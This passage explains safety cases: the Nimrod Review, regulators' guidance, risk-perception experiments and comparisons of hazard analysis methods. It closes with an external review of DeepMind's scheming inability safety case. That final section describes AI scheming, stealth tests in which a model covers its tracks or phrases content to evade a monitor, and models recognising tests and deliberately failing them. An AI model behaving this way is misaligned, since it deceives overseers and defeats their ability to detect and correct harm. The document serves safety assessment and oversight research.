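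In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The Review recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep the concept but rename it the "Risk Case", so that authors would think about managing risk and stop assuming the aircraft was safe. The Ministry would write these cases itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case and one risk register.

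The new name came with a different top claim. Haddon-Cave agreed with Kelly and John McDermid that an author should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should say where more work is needed. In such a case, the author can include an unfinished entry like H73, report that nobody knows how likely the fire is, and ask for money to find out, without admitting that the whole document has failed.

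Renaming the safety case a "Risk Case" can't do much alone. An author can assume that the risks are controlled as easily as assume that the aircraft is safe, and H73 would have passed as a controlled risk because the safety case described controls that didn't exist. In *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the consultancy Risktec defines a Risk Case as a "reasonable confirmation" that managers have reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A writer who sets out to confirm this is already close to the bias that the new name was supposed to prevent.

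The Ministry kept the name "safety case", and the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses it. One likely reason is that other industries, defence contractors and the Ministry's own standards all used the term, so a new one for military aircraft alone would have caused confusion. The Authority had already found that people in military aviation used "safety case" inconsistently, with various prefixes.

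The Authority adopted more of the substance. It makes a named person responsible for the safety case of each aircraft in service, usually a senior officer in charge of flying it. The top claim is that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. An author therefore has to consider how crews use the aircraft as well as its design. The Nimrod safety case left out how crews used the aircraft when it described the duct as hot only during engine start.

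The Authority also asks for all three kinds of argument, using a model based on "Risk, Rules and Confidence". The organisation is asked to show that it manages the hazards, that it complies with regulations, and that there is good reason to trust the argument and evidence. The third part is similar to the separate confidence argument that Hawkins and colleagues proposed. For the Nimrod, it would have been the place to state who had read BAE Systems' reports.

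### What regulators now tell assessors

The Military Aviation Authority deliberately provides no template for a safety case, because people could fill one in without thinking much. It warns reviewers to be suspicious when every safety case in a field starts to look the same. It tells them to ask whether the author has made the arguments the system needs or fitted its problems into a previously accepted structure. It also reminds them that people easily limit their thinking to risks already on paper and neglect those nobody has identified.

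Haddon-Cave had seen Goal Structuring Notation charts that were yards long, and he warned that complexity can give false comfort. The Authority tells authors and reviewers to judge the reasoning and not to let the presentation distract them. It also notes that organisations often overlook the ability to criticise a safety case, which it treats as a separate skill from writing one.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has taken up the same lessons. Its guide for inspectors has one appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the shortcomings and traps from the Nimrod Review. Inspectors can therefore check a safety case for mistakes made in earlier ones.

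It is still difficult to agree on what the ratings mean. Hill describes an exercise in which British nuclear safety specialists ranked eight terms, including "unlikely", "incredible" and "not credible", by probability. They placed "not credible" everywhere from second to eighth. When they discussed how to define it, their figures ranged from less than 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10 million. An author and an assessor could both accept that a fire is "not credible" even though their estimates of its probability differ by a factor of 100. An assessor who asks for the number and the records behind it is much more likely to catch an error like the one in the Nimrod's leak rate.

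Written guidance may also do little to change what people do. Many of Haddon-Cave's criticisms had been made before. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard that outside consultants wrote safety cases, that companies produced them mainly to satisfy regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the case was adequate. Cullen published his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

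Some of the old wording is still in use. In the Ministry of Defence's guidance for people who buy military equipment, one purpose of a safety case is to document evidence that "all identified risks are tolerable". The Nimrod team could have met that requirement by rating H73 correctly and dealing with the leaking couplings, without ever considering the fuel that overflowed during refuelling.

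## Experiments and comparisons: what a given breakdown leads people to miss

Nobody can test whether a differently organised safety case would have helped the project team notice more risks before the Nimrod was lost. Psychologists have tested a simpler version of that question by giving people the same problem with parts of the breakdown missing.

### A car that will not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a fault tree of possible reasons why a car might fail to start. Participants imagined 100 trips that began late because the engine wouldn't start, and estimated how many of these delays belonged to each branch. The chapter *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives details of the experiment.

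The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh labeled "All Other Problems". The researchers showed this version to 93 college students and a version without three of the named branches to two smaller groups. They warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, so a student who saw no battery branch should have counted flat batteries under "All Other Problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics.

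| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All Other Problems" on the full tree | On the shortened tree | If nobody had forgotten anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

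The last column adds up what people with the full tree gave to the removed branches and to "All Other Problems". In every group, the estimate rose by less than half as much as it should have. Removing a branch made people underrate even a fault as familiar as a flat battery. Students who saw no battery branch gave 22.7% to everything missing from their tree, less than the 26.4% that students with the full tree gave to the battery alone.

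People attributed the delays from the missing branches to the branches that were still listed. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%. A reader who makes the same mistake with a safety case will overrate the listed hazards and underrate the unlisted ones, and may spend money on the wrong controls.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, but they did somewhat better than the students. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing delays to "All Other Problems", while the students moved about 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

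A second study found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars failed to start less often overall. This result is more worrying for safety cases, because people left part of the risk out of their estimates altogether. In the first study, the estimates had to add up to 100, so people could only shift delays from one branch to another.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. An author could influence readers this way, perhaps without meaning to. If the software company's log for its coding agent listed "back door in the login code" and "back door in the payment code" separately, readers would probably think back doors were a bigger problem than if one entry covered both.

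The experiment's "correct" figures come from other participants' opinions, not garage records, so it shows that the layout changed people's answers but not which answers were closest to the truth. The participants also had no responsibility for the result, whereas a safety-case reviewer may have weeks to do the work and a career at stake. In other ways the test was easier than a real review. The participants knew about cars, they had a branch for everything else, and the instructions told them they would need it. Safety cases rarely have such a branch, and the reviewer of a new technology may have no experience that would bring the missing hazard to mind.

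### Why the missing causes disappear

The researchers themselves attributed their results to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They had seen this in an earlier study, in which people judged homicide to be about as frequent a cause of death as stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people. Newspaper coverage may partly explain that error. Two American papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. On this account, a fault tree also makes the causes it mentions easier to think of.

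Two other explanations don't require people to have forgotten anything. The categories may be ambiguous, so a student who sees no battery branch might reasonably count a flat battery under "starting system". People may also assume that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes, and so reasonably give little weight to "All Other Problems".

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found that professional managers also underestimated the likelihood of unlisted causes, and they favoured availability as the explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then tested three explanations against each other: availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the cover story was and, separately, observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatens likelihood estimates,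 and that ambiguity adds to the problem when the designer of a tree can't eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like.

The students got a warning, but it evidently didn't bring the battery to mind. This suggests that they may not have missed it because they trusted the diagram too much, since a warning might have been enough to correct that. Credibility could still matter more outside the laboratory, because a cover story is less credible than a document that a large manufacturer has spent years preparing.

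### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a more general account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone weighs A against an alternative B, the judged probability of A is

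P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now suppose that A covers two possibilities without naming them, and that A₁ and A₂ name them. According to the theory,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the possibilities within A can therefore raise the judged probability of A, and naming those within B can lower it. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that an American death had a natural cause. Others estimated the parts separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same set of causes.

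The software company could get a similar result by asking its managers what will cause the coding agent's next serious failure. Suppose "a security flaw" and "something else" each have a support of 4. The managers will put the chance of something else at 4/8, or 50%. The company then replaces "something else" with "a faulty update", "a fault the engineers no longer understand" and "any other cause", which have supports of 3, 2 and 2. These add up to 7, so the managers will now put the chance of something other than a security flaw at 7/11, or 64%. The chance they give a security flaw falls from 50% to 36%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

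Tversky and Koehler tested whether people raise their estimates because they take the question as a hint, for example that cancer must be more common than they thought if a researcher mentions it. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit couldn't be a hint because it came from the person's own telephone number, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

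Doctors also give diagnoses less probability when a list doesn't name them. In one experiment, physicians at Stanford read about a woman with abdominal pain. One group divided the probability between two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. A second group's list also named three other ordinary diagnoses, including appendicitis, and this group gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

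A longer list does not necessarily give more accurate numbers. People who judge each item separately can give probabilities that total well over 100%, and Slovic and colleagues found that people generally overestimated rare causes of death, such as botulism and tornadoes. Analysts who estimate a safety case's branches one at a time could therefore overstate the risk from those branches and understate the risk from anything the branches leave out. These errors push the total in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

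A rival explanation, which doesn't involve forgetting, is that people start by giving every category they are shown the same probability and then don't adjust enough. Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest this in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, where they found that people's estimates drift towards an equal share for each category. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment, supported this effect but found that it depended more on context than the researchers had expected.

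A pull towards equal shares probably can't explain the car experiment alone. The shortened tree had four categories, so an equal share would be 25%. That pull should bring "All Other Problems" down from 46.8% or 61.1% towards 25%, but all three groups' estimates were below 25%. Something else must have lowered them, and availability is the obvious candidate. Equal shares could help to explain why splitting a branch makes it look more important, because each half gets its own share.

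### How sure people are

A reviewer who doubts a list will probably look for gaps, so it matters how confident people are when they have missed something. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. A second group heard a 20-minute lecture on probability first and gave extreme odds less often. Even so, when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were right only 83% of the time, instead of at least 98%.

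The cyberattack argument from Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. If seven independent claims each had a 73% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 11%. Engineers who have tested their own system should do much better than students guessing about causes of death. But a completeness claim is about things nobody has tested, so it may be closer to a guess than the other claims in the tree.

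Experts who have to go beyond their data don't reliably do better. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each offered a range they gave a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would happen about once in 128 attempts. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study said it was certain that the study had understated its margins of error but couldn't say by how much.

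Slovic and colleagues also collected examples of what experts tend to overlook. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly damage rose.

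In the first two examples, an engineer could have shown that each system worked and still missed what would happen when one fire or one loss of pressure affected several of them. The levees are harder to fit into any of the three structures. They worked as their designers intended, and the extra damage came from what people did because they felt safe. The researchers picked these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often each kind of mistake happens.

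### Two methods on the same system

While the laboratory work is about how people read a breakdown, other studies examine how people produce one, by applying two hazard analysis methods to the same system and comparing the resulting lists.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two hazard analysis methods at a clinic for patients who take drugs to prevent blood clots. One workshop used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a team works through prompts about what could go wrong. The other used a version of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) designed for health care. Participants identified 61 risks with SWIFT and 72 with FMEA. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other.

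If each risk matched at most one risk on the other list, the workshops had no more than 30 risks in common. Together they would then have found at least 103 different risks, and the longer list included at most 70% of them. A clinic that ran only one workshop would have had a list of 60 or 70 risks, with nothing on it to suggest that dozens more were missing.

Potts and colleagues also compared the lists with risks the clinic already knew about from incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board discussions. They found little overlap here either. This doesn't prove that the workshops failed, because they were meant to identify what might go wrong next rather than what already had. But a method that misses known problems has probably missed unknown ones as well.

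The study can't establish that the methods themselves led to the different findings, because two teams using the same method might also have produced lists with little in common. Potts and colleagues note that earlier research had found some of these methods unreliable. Someone would have to run each method several times to separate its effect from ordinary variation between workshops. The practical advice is the same in either case, because a second search finds more risks.

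Comparisons of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with older methods have produced conflicting results. Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that STPA has found everything the older methods found in such comparisons and much more, especially software problems and problems that involve no failed component. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts didn't know had happened. This is a better test than a count of hazards, because the analysts couldn't work backwards from the answer. But Leveson invented STPA, and people who believe in a method may apply it with more care. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both STPA and failure mode analysis to a car's collision avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar.

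Part of the disagreement may come from how people count. One analyst might write only "the brake command is wrong". An analyst using STPA would ask whether the command could be missing, unnecessary, too late or too short, and could list four entries for the same brakes. The second list is four times as long, but it may not contain four times as many dangers. A fair comparison has to match the entries one by one, and someone has to judge what counts as a match, preferably without knowing which method produced each entry.

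Most organisations never find out how much a second method would add. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which 49 used a single method and only 12 used two. Failure mode analysis was used in 48 of the 62. If that method misses a kind of hazard, radiotherapy departments could all miss it and still reassure each other, because their lists of hazards would look alike.

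A team using failure mode analysis can also drop a hazard after finding it. The team scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. Failures above a chosen cut-off count as high-risk. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 10 and the cut-off is 50. An error that could kill a patient, but is rare and fairly easy to detect, might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A moderate error rated 4 on every scale scores 64. The team would have to deal with the moderate error but could leave the fatal one alone.

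There is less comparative evidence for AI. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent, and concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a demonstration by one analyst. To find out what STPA added, a second team would have to analyse the same agent using the expert workshops that AI companies already use.

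### Flaws in real safety cases

The third kind of evidence comes from safety cases written for real systems. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for bad reasoning in real safety arguments and built a taxonomy of the fallacies they found, including circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. A reviewer can use such a taxonomy as a checklist, but it mostly helps with checking the written argument, which may start from an incomplete list of hazards even if it has no errors in its logic.

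The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) lists common problems in safety cases, including ways they miss or understate risks. Some leave out important faults such as fires, treat human error superficially, or omit the supply of services on which a safety system depends. Others include a fault but give it an unrealistically low frequency. Some treat two dangers separately when one can cause the other, as an earthquake can cause a tsunami.

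The regulator also describes how an assumption can come to be treated as fact. Early in a safety case, the writer assumes that two safety systems are far enough apart for a fire not to reach both, and nobody checks. Later sections treat the separation as established, so a reader who starts there has no reason to question it. At Browns Ferry, where such an assumption was false, one fire disabled several safety systems.

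Large safety cases can fail in a way that small ones don't, because the work is divided into many documents that reviewers approve individually. Everyone then assumes that the whole safety case is fit for purpose because every part has been signed off. That assumption is an administrative version of the completeness claim. Each reviewer can honestly say that their own document was adequate, but none of them was responsible for checking whether the documents together missed anything.

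The inspectors also noticed a bias in expert judgement. When authors rely on it, it usually supports the safety case and hardly ever concludes that the plant needs improvement. Impartial experts would sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. This is better evidence of bias than the Nimrod errors because it comes from many safety cases, not just one that ended in disaster. However, the regulator doesn't say how many cases it looked at or how often it saw each problem, and it doesn't sort the problems by the structure of the argument. An inspector can use the list to decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether a hazard-based case omits more than a property-based one.

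Interviews add the views of people who write safety arguments. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people who worked on safety-critical software and interviewed the nine who agreed. They included developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from an American federal agency, with between 6 and 25 years of experience.

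Three of them said that writing a safety case made developers think more rigorously about safety. One analyst described writing down an argument, noticing an assumption in it, and only then asking whether there was any evidence for it. If this happens often, the structure reveals risks while the author is still writing. But some participants thought the method was too flexible, because a manufacturer that overlooks some aspect of safety can leave it out of the argument. They rated size as the most important problem. They found large safety cases hard to navigate and understand, and the available software didn't help much.

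The participants also rated the benefits from 1 to 5, and clearer communication and better thinking about safety each averaged 3.86. Seven whole-number ratings can average 3.86 but eight or nine can't, so two of the nine participants apparently didn't answer. Cheng and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and safety conferences, and people who had given up on safety cases would have had little reason to take part. The interviews are a good source of ideas about how safety cases help or fail, but they can't show how often either happens, because engineers can't report hazards they never noticed.

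### Whether safety cases work

The basic question of whether safety cases make systems safer is still open. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research and found very little on this question, but a great deal on how to structure, review and automate safety cases. Reports on large projects that used safety cases were little more than detailed anecdotes.

The most systematic earlier study, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, collected seven claims that people make in favor of safety cases. One is that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, which is close to saying that they leave out fewer risks. The evidence came from published literature and from interviews in which practitioners reported on their own work. Graydon turned such claims into testable hypotheses of the form "this kind of argument gives this person more of some benefit than that alternative".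 Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think this is progress but point out that this form omits the type of system and the setting, either of which could change the answer.

They also argue that it makes little sense to test whether a safety case has any effect at all, since it must have some effect if it costs money that the company could have spent on other safety work. They would prefer researchers to write down rival accounts of how safety cases affect engineers and look for evidence that favours one over another. For example, writing an argument might make engineers notice gaps, as the analyst in the interviews described, or it might make them defend a design they have already chosen. If the first account is right, hazard logs should grow and designs should change while engineers are writing the safety case, whereas if the second is right, very little besides the document should change.

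Accident statistics don't settle the matter any more easily. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant pointed to Britain's good workplace safety record, which had attracted interest from other governments. Leveson replied that Britain's record was exceptional at least a century before it had safety cases. Civil aviation and the American navy's submarine safety programme also have excellent records, and neither uses safety cases.

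Differences in staffing make such comparisons even harder. Leveson reports that Norway had about 100 staff for compliance and audits at 105 offshore oil and gas installations, or roughly one per installation, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or roughly one for every 58. If Norwegian platforms have fewer accidents, the reason could be the kind of argument the regulator asks for, or simply more inspection.

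Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, defended safety cases in principle but agreed that neither side had the evidence for sweeping claims. Rae doubted that anyone could find out which form of regulation works best, and suggested experiments on smaller questions: which errors reviewers are good at finding, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses or gets in the way, and how much worse they do if told that the system is probably safe.

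The most direct test of whether structure affects which risks people find would randomly assign them to write hazard-based, process-based or property-based arguments about the same system, then count the risks each group found. In their 2021 review, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins knew of no body of controlled studies and named this lack as one of the obstacles to judging safety cases. Of the nearest attempts, the wheel-brake comparison by Hawkins and colleagues had no random assignment, and Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether notation influences the structure of the argument people write. An effect on structure would not establish an effect on the risks found, since two arguments can have different structures and omit the same hazards.

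Nobody has done it on a real project, because companies rarely publish their safety cases and no manager would pay three teams to write three arguments for one aircraft. A smaller version looks feasible. Researchers could describe a fairly simple system, such as the coding agent, and hide 20 known hazards in the description. They would also need assessors who could recognise hazards the researchers hadn't thought of, because otherwise participants would get no credit for finding them.

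The cost depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that engineers typically find between 7 and 13 of the 20 hazards, with a standard deviation of 3, and that a difference of two hazards between structures would be worth knowing about. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each group needs

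n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 36 engineers.

Three groups would need 108 engineers. At an assumed £3,000 each for a week's work, their time would cost £324,000, less than the Ministry of Defence paid for the Nimrod safety case.

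## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Nobody has run such an experiment on AI systems either, but one AI safety case has had a detailed public review. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, with a diagram of the whole argument. In April 2026, a group of outsiders analyzed that argument piece by piece and described their method in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

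### DeepMind's argument

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model can do severe harm this way only if it has two capabilities, situational awareness and stealth. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which restates the argument for a later model, defines situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight.

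The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Like other inability arguments, this one has two premises. The first is that severe harm requires both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

For the first premise, DeepMind considered three ways a model might do harm: sabotaging code, research or decisions. For the stealth requirement, it argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, it cited expert consensus.

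For the second premise, DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model acts as a customer support agent that has to resolve as many requests as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model has to work out when it can cheat safely. In one situational awareness test, the task needs a longer answer than the model's settings let it write at a time, so it can finish only if it notices the limit and changes its own settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly enough for DeepMind to call it "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming.

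### A model of the system

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four months of one person's work in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

After reading the case individually, the reviewers tried to establish what it covered and found that DeepMind had left several things undefined. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not described what tools the model could use, who would supervise it, or how much harm counted as "severe". The reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

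They then drew their own model of the system. In the safety case, DeepMind mostly treats the system as a language model that turns text into text, with people checking the result. The reviewers' version has eleven parts, one of which is the language model. Two are people, one who sets the task and one who reviews the work. Three are pieces of software that plan the agent's steps, assemble the information it sees and store its memories. The other five are access permissions, tools, safety monitors, logs and emergency procedures.

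This helped the reviewers see that a model's surroundings can supply some of the capabilities it lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running might learn this from a document an employee gives it, and notes from earlier sessions might fill in more. A model that isn't especially good at hiding might still cause harm through a series of actions that each look harmless. A model could therefore be dangerous at a lower level of capability than the one DeepMind tested for.

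The reviewers also say that DeepMind tested only the language model. That is a little too strong, because they themselves report that the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer in the awareness tests. But most of those tests lasted a single session, so they couldn't show what a model might learn about its surroundings over several weeks of work.

### Routes to severe harm

Next, the reviewers brainstormed risk pathways, which are sequences of events through which the system could cause harm. For each pathway, they asked which capabilities the model would need.

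| Route to severe harm | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens the company's safety tools during routine work, and a more capable successor exploits this | Probably needed | Helpful |
| Staff rely on AI so much that they no longer understand or control their own systems | Not needed | Not needed |
| A misaligned model attacks directly | Needed, but its surroundings may supply some | Needed, but its surroundings may supply some |
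| A researcher mistakenly gives a model under test excessive access and an open internet connection | Helpful | Helpful |
| An engineer approves a coding agent's faulty change to a live service | Helpful | Helpful |
| A security tool's rushed repair introduces a new weakness | Helpful | Helpful |

In the coding example, an agent changes the settings of a cloud service. The change passes the automatic checks, and a reviewer approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Normal variation in traffic then causes the service to fail for payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The agent needs only the ability to write and modify code.

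Over-reliance can lead to harm through the same slow loss of understanding that stopped the payment system in the software company's example. The reviewers consider this highly plausible wherever oversight is weak, even if the model is fully aligned. DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness would provide no evidence about this risk, even if the results were perfect.

The accidental routes count against DeepMind's top claim if it also covers models that aren't scheming. Most of the paper is about scheming, which these routes don't involve. But the top claim doesn't mention scheming, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind could narrow the claim to scheming, which would make it easier to defend but less useful to someone deciding whether the model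 is safe to use.

The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, since either might be enough for some kinds of harm. This would help with routes to harm that need awareness but not stealth, such as gradually weakening safety tools, but not with routes that need neither.

The reviewers brainstormed the routes in the table and judged their plausibility themselves. Google may already have controls that block some of these routes, but the reviewers, as outsiders, could not check. However, they needed only one credible route to challenge the first premise, and several of theirs involve events no more unusual than an engineer approving a bad change.

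### Accidents and a rogue trader

The reviewers also looked for real events that contradict DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Their main examples are the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading losses.

Only the CrowdStrike outage is likely to meet the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, because Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. Their figure for UK losses from the outage comes from an article whose headline says it "could cost UK economy up to £2.3bn", so it is an estimate rather than a tally of actual losses. But the disruption was worldwide, so it seems safe to assume that total losses exceeded $1 billion.

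An accident is still imperfect evidence about sabotage. CrowdStrike's checks happened to miss one error, but a saboteur would have to find an error that the checks would miss. An employee who kept submitting harmful changes to find one would probably attract attention. An AI agent that submits thousands of changes a week could try many more times, and its failed attempts might look like ordinary bugs.

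The reviewers mention a better example only in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid enormous bets behind fictitious trades. The trading was deliberate and covert, and the loss was well above the threshold. DeepMind could reply that the trader must have had top human-level stealth, but it never defined that term precisely. If anyone who succeeds in causing severe harm counts as having it, no example could contradict the claim.

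The diagram also made it easy to compare DeepMind's evidence with its description of that evidence. DeepMind said that "threat modelling and examples" supported its claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with no examples. The "expert consensus" on situational awareness consisted of two works. An essay by Ajeya Cotra supports the view that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but doesn't specify how much. A paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues also discusses ways for AI to go wrong that need no situational awareness.

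### How much the tests show

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely each one would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
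| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

The evidence shows how the model did on these tests better than it shows what the model could do at Google. One reason is that nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to notice the same thing, that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it is bad at using tools or gives up too easily.

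A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model without situational awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test as a model that has it, and we start with even odds. If the tests are independent and the model fails all eleven, the probability that it lacks awareness rises to about 99%. If the nine similar tests count as one, there are only three independent failures, and the probability rises to about 77%. The right answer is probably in between, because nine similar tests provide a little more evidence than one.

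The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests provided much support for DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor doesn't catch it. The customer support test is less informative because a model might do badly at it through poor planning. In the decision sabotage test, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, which the reviewers count as weak evidence against the claim.

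Two members of the team weighed the evidence this way. They found that doing so made them examine it from several angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful. This seems right, because learning that nine tests are nearly the same is more helpful than learning that the evidence is "weak".

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against a safety case. They argued only that DeepMind had not justified its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, and did not try to show that the model would.

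The most serious objection in the counter-case about testing is that DeepMind's reasoning may be circular. A model with situational awareness might recognise a test of that ability and fail it on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but took no steps to rule it out.

There is some reason to take the problem seriously. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes correctly recognised a simulated scenario as a test, and typically behaved more safely when they did. Recognising a test is a kind of situational awareness that tests about configuration files could easily miss.

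The reviewers also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can establish by observing behaviour alone. This difficulty led aviation to prescribe steps for software developers to follow. But the objection applies to every leading AI model, so it reveals little about this safety case in particular.

The second counter-case concerns DeepMind's assumption that people would supervise AI at least as closely and effectively as they supervise employees. AI can work faster than people and produce more than they can read, and many copies of a model may share the same flaw. People also get tired, learn to trust a system that is usually right, and work for companies that save money by checking less. If AI helps write the monitoring software, oversight depends partly on the system it is meant to control.

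In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that tests of a product can't justify its use without evidence about the organisation behind it. If DeepMind doesn't control changes to the model, its test results may describe a version that nobody uses any more, as in the software company's records. If nobody independently checks the testing software, the scores may be wrong. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure, and staff need suitable training and the freedom to report problems.

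This is a good argument for adding process evidence to a property-based safety case. But DeepMind may have had some or all of these controls and not mentioned them, so the reviewers could show only that the published argument left them out. The reviewers also omitted their detailed diagrams for two of their counter-cases to save space, so those two are harder to examine than DeepMind's argument.

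### First impressions and the structured review

When the reviewers finished, they reread the doubts they had written down after first reading the safety case. Between them, they had already noticed many of the problems they later analysed in detail and judged the case incomplete. The members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance had noticed more.

The comparison can't show how much the structured method contributed, because the first reading was already quite structured. The reviewers had spent the previous week studying the method, and DeepMind had laid out its argument as a tree. The reviewers also don't report how many problems they found at each stage. The later work certainly made some objections more specific. For example, a suspicion that accidents might matter is much easier to act on once someone has described an accident and listed the capabilities it requires.

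The structured review also failed to develop four significant points from the first reading:

- DeepMind asked whether the model could scheme, and not whether it was inclined to.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it to some degree.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called its argument an inability argument, but it relied on human oversight, which made it partly a control argument.

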